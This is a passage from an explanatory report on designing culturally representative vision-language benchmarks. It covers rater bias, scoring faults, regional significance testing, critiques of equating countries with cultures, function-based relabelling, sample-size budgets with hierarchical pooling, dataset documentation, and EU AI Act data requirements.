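Agreement between checkers is harder to interpret when they come from different countries. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. A rule that keeps only items rated at least 4 out of 5 could therefore reject more items from Japan than from the United States, even if they were equally good. Asking checkers to answer each item's question instead of rating it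 avoids this problem.

Checkers also need to look for correct answers that the scoring would reject. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to the reading test DROP and changed the spelling, date format or time format without changing the meaning. DROP's official exact-match scoring accepted 100% of the original answers but only 33.3% of the changed ones. The sample was small, and the true fall could be anywhere from 36 to 92 percentage points. A vision-language test with typed answers can have the same fault, for example by accepting "stove" but not "cooker".

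Reporting results by group requires a way to separate real differences from chance. For each object in GeoDE, Ramaswamy and colleagues randomly split the images into six groups 500 times and recorded CLIP's accuracy in each group to estimate how much it would vary if region made no difference. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in the best or worst real region fell outside the range that contained 95% of the random results. After a correction for testing 40 objects at once, this was still true for 21.

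A real difference in accuracy between groups can have a cause other than group membership. Xiang and colleagues found that models detected people with darker skin more accurately in FHIBE, while another dataset, FACET, showed the opposite. The difference was no longer statistically significant among FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible, so they infer that hidden body parts caused most of the difference. The smaller number of images could also explain the loss of significance, but they could investigate the cause only because the images had labels for pose and visibility.

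Readers can also use detailed labels to split a dataset into groups too small to compare reliably. Dividing FHIBE by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. Xiang and colleagues therefore compared only groups with at least ten people.

### Is a country a culture?

Most of these quotas are set by country or multi-country region. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies, mostly of image generators, and found that they most often represented culture through demographic stand-ins such as nationality.

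In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) object to treating countries as cultures, because national borders are products of politics and colonial history, and many ways of life cross them or differ within them. A label such as "Middle Eastern culture" hides differences of class, religion, generation and region, and leaves out people who have moved. They also object to treating a few annotators as representative of a nation, and a majority vote as the truth about customs that people dispute.

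Their second criticism is of describing a culture with a list. Anthropologists once described cultures by their traits, such as foods, clothes and festivals. Franz Boas rejected such lists early in the twentieth century, and Clifford Geertz later argued that anthropologists should interpret what actions mean to the people involved. CVLUE's categories include chopsticks, for example, but a model that recognises chopsticks in every image may still not know why a Chinese family would object to someone standing them upright in a bowl of rice, which recalls an offering to the dead.

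AlKhamissi and colleagues examined about 20 hand-picked text benchmarks and excluded vision-language tests, so their work shows kinds of error but not how common each one is. In their table, only six benchmarks equate nations with cultures, while all but one draw on online platforms with a skewed user base. Oh and colleagues argue that culture also affects tests that seem unrelated to it. One of their examples is judging the sentiment of beer reviews, which matters little where alcohol is illegal.

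The proposed remedies mostly involve the communities being represented. Kiden and colleagues held workshops in which people helped design the evaluation of image generators, and 59 people from 19 countries took part in the project. They concluded, among other things, that members of a culture should evaluate how it is depicted. Members can find problems that outsiders would not think to test for, but Kiden and colleagues acknowledge that this approach takes a lot of resources, and the results are harder to compare across dozens of places.

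### Grouping objects by what they are for

*Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the categories, relabelling Dollar Street by function. Beds and straw mats go under "sleeping", and charcoal stoves go under "providing heat for cooking". The atlas has 46 functions and 288 objects, and each pairing of object and function has at least one published source, usually an ethnography. One object can serve several functions. Charcoal, for example, is used as cooking fuel in a photograph from Togo and for cleaning teeth in one from Malawi.

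The relabelling identified objects already in the pictures. Nwatu and colleagues looked for the atlas's 100 rarest objects in the label lists of seven datasets. COCO's 80 labels include two of them and GeoDE's 40 include none. Dollar Street's own list has only five, although all 100 came from its photographs. Better labels can improve coverage without new images, as Visual Genome's free-form descriptions did for COCO.

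The new labels also have weaknesses. One model described each picture and another extracted the object's name, so the objects that models recognise worst are the most likely to be misnamed. The researchers corrected 1,458 names by hand. They also report that 38% of images had an original label that did not match the object shown, but a language model produced that figure too.

Searching by function narrowed the gap in CLIP's results between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points, but it lowered the overall success rate. For example, a search for something that cleans dishes also returned the dishes. Function is therefore more useful for planning coverage than for replacing names entirely. It also does not answer the objection about meaning, because describing a moon cake as something to eat leaves out what it means to people.

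### Why countries remain useful

Countries are practical units for sampling. A test-maker can look up how many people live in Kenya, set a quota and check where each photograph was taken, and someone else can repeat the count. No census gives the number of people in "Swahili culture", and two careful researchers could draw its boundary differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues themselves accept that the nation can be useful as one layer among several, and that surveys allow large-scale comparisons.

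A country average can also be accurate when groups within the country differ. Suppose a model is right on 80% of photographs from four-fifths of a country's population and on 40% of those from a minority that makes up the rest. Its average of 72% correctly describes how well it works for the population as a whole, and is misleading only when someone applies it to the minority. A set of 1,090 items sampled in proportion to population would include about 218 from the minority, enough to estimate the 40% to within about 6.5 percentage points if someone recorded which items those were.

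The strongest version of the criticism is compatible with quotas by country, but answering it also requires test-makers to record language, income, and whether each place is urban or rural. They must let people from each place choose the concepts, and report "accuracy on photographs from Kenya" rather than "understanding of Kenyan culture". Quotas cannot ensure that a dataset captures what a practice means, because that depends on who writes the questions.

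### A budget for thirty regions

To compare 30 regions and detect a gap between 80% and 75% accuracy, a test-maker would need 1,090 independent items per region, or 32,700 in total. The photographs would cost about $35,000 at GeoDE's rate, or about $350,000 plus fixed costs at FHIBE's rate per collected image. Writing and checking the questions would cost extra.

Several common requirements raise the total:

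| Requirement | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a five-point gap between any two chosen regions | 32,700 |
| The same for each of ten scene types | 327,000 |
| Similar items, with a design effect of 3.7 | about 121,000 |
| All 435 pairs of regions, with a 5% chance of any false alarm | about 92,000 |

The last row compares 30 regions, which form 435 pairs. Testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about 22 false alarms even if the model worked equally well everywhere. Dividing the 5% by 435 prevents this, but each region then needs nearly 3,100 items.

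Asking a simpler question reduces the number of test items needed more than any statistical method does. If the test-maker compares each region with the other 29 combined, the combined side has almost no chance error, and about 605 items per region are enough. The total is then 18,150, a reduction of 44%. This comparison shows which regions the model does unusually badly on, which is often what people want to know, but not whether two particular regions, such as Peru and Vietnam, differ.

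A hierarchical model, a relative of the mixed model that NIST used, can also help by letting regions borrow information from one another. It treats the regions' true accuracies as spread around a common average with standard deviation *τ*. The estimate for a region is then

A region's estimated score is *w* × (the region's own score) + (1 − *w*) × (the average of all regions), where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*) and *k* = *p*(1 − *p*) / *τ*².

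Here *n* is the number of items from the region and *p* is the typical accuracy. Using the average effectively adds *k* items to each region, however many it already has. The table shows the effect at 80% accuracy, assuming the average and the spread are known.

| Spread between regions (*τ*) | Items gained per region (*k*) | 95% interval with 100 items | 95% interval with 1,090 items |
|---|---|---|---|
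| No pooling | 0 | ±7.8 points | ±2.4 points |
| 10 points | 16 | ±7.3 points | ±2.4 points |
| 5 points | 64 | ±6.1 points | ±2.3 points |
| 2 points | 400 | ±3.5 points | ±2.0 points |

Pooling therefore helps a lot when regions are alike and each has few items, and hardly at all when they differ widely. It also pulls estimates for unusual regions towards the average, which can hide part of the failure the test was meant to find. For example, if a model's accuracy is 60% in one region and 80% on average, with a spread of 5 points across regions and 100 items per region, the expected estimate for that region is about 68%.

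Adding known characteristics of the regions to the model can reduce this problem. If income explains three-quarters of the variance between regions, the remaining spread falls from 5 to 2.5 points, and the gain rises from 64 to 256 items per region. The model then pulls a poor region's estimate towards those of other poor regions instead of towards the overall average.

The same approach can make a split by scene practical. The original 32,700 items provide about 109 for each of the 300 combinations of region and scene. A statistical model that assumes each region and each scene adds or subtracts a fixed amount has to estimate only 39 quantities instead of 300. But this assumes, for example, that kitchens are no harder in one region than in another after adjusting for the overall difference between regions. If the vision-language model fails mainly on kitchens where people cook with charcoal,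 the assumption is false for the combinations that matter most, so the test-maker should collect extra items for them and estimate them separately.

### Recording whom the set is for

Users of a test set can judge these choices only if its makers write them down. Nayeem and Rafiei checked the public documentation of 16 resources for six kinds of information. They distinguished information that was only mentioned from information recorded in a form others can inspect, such as a data field or a published scoring rule. The last column of the table shows what an entry might contain for the imaginary app for blind people.

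| Information | Mentioned | Inspectable | Example entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the content | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | App users who agreed to share their photographs |
| Intended users and setting | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | Blind users in Kenya and India, with a country and scene label on each item |
| Annotators | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 | Country, language and pay of each question-writer |
| Local conventions | 4 of 16 | 1 of 16 | British spelling and metric units |
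| Scoring of alternative answers | 12 of 16 | 11 of 16 | "Stove", "cooker" and the Swahili "jiko" all count |
| Source and location data | 6 of 16 | 5 of 16 | Country and month of each photograph |

All 16 datasets in the sample recorded their sources in a form that others could inspect, but none did so for their intended users. The sample consists of 11 text benchmarks and the five image-text collections discussed earlier, so it provides only indirect evidence about vision-language tests. The standard for intended users is also demanding, since a general-purpose benchmark may not be designed for any particular users. But without a stated population, nobody can calculate how far a set's 80:20 or 50:50 split departs from it.

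European law requires this comparison for some products. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and complete as possible in view of the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system. These requirements apply to the system's provider, not to the makers of research benchmarks. A provider that relies on a public benchmark therefore has to show that the benchmark suits the product's users, and the benchmark's documentation will rarely be enough to show this.

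Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers can find the date that applies to them in the current consolidated text of the Act.
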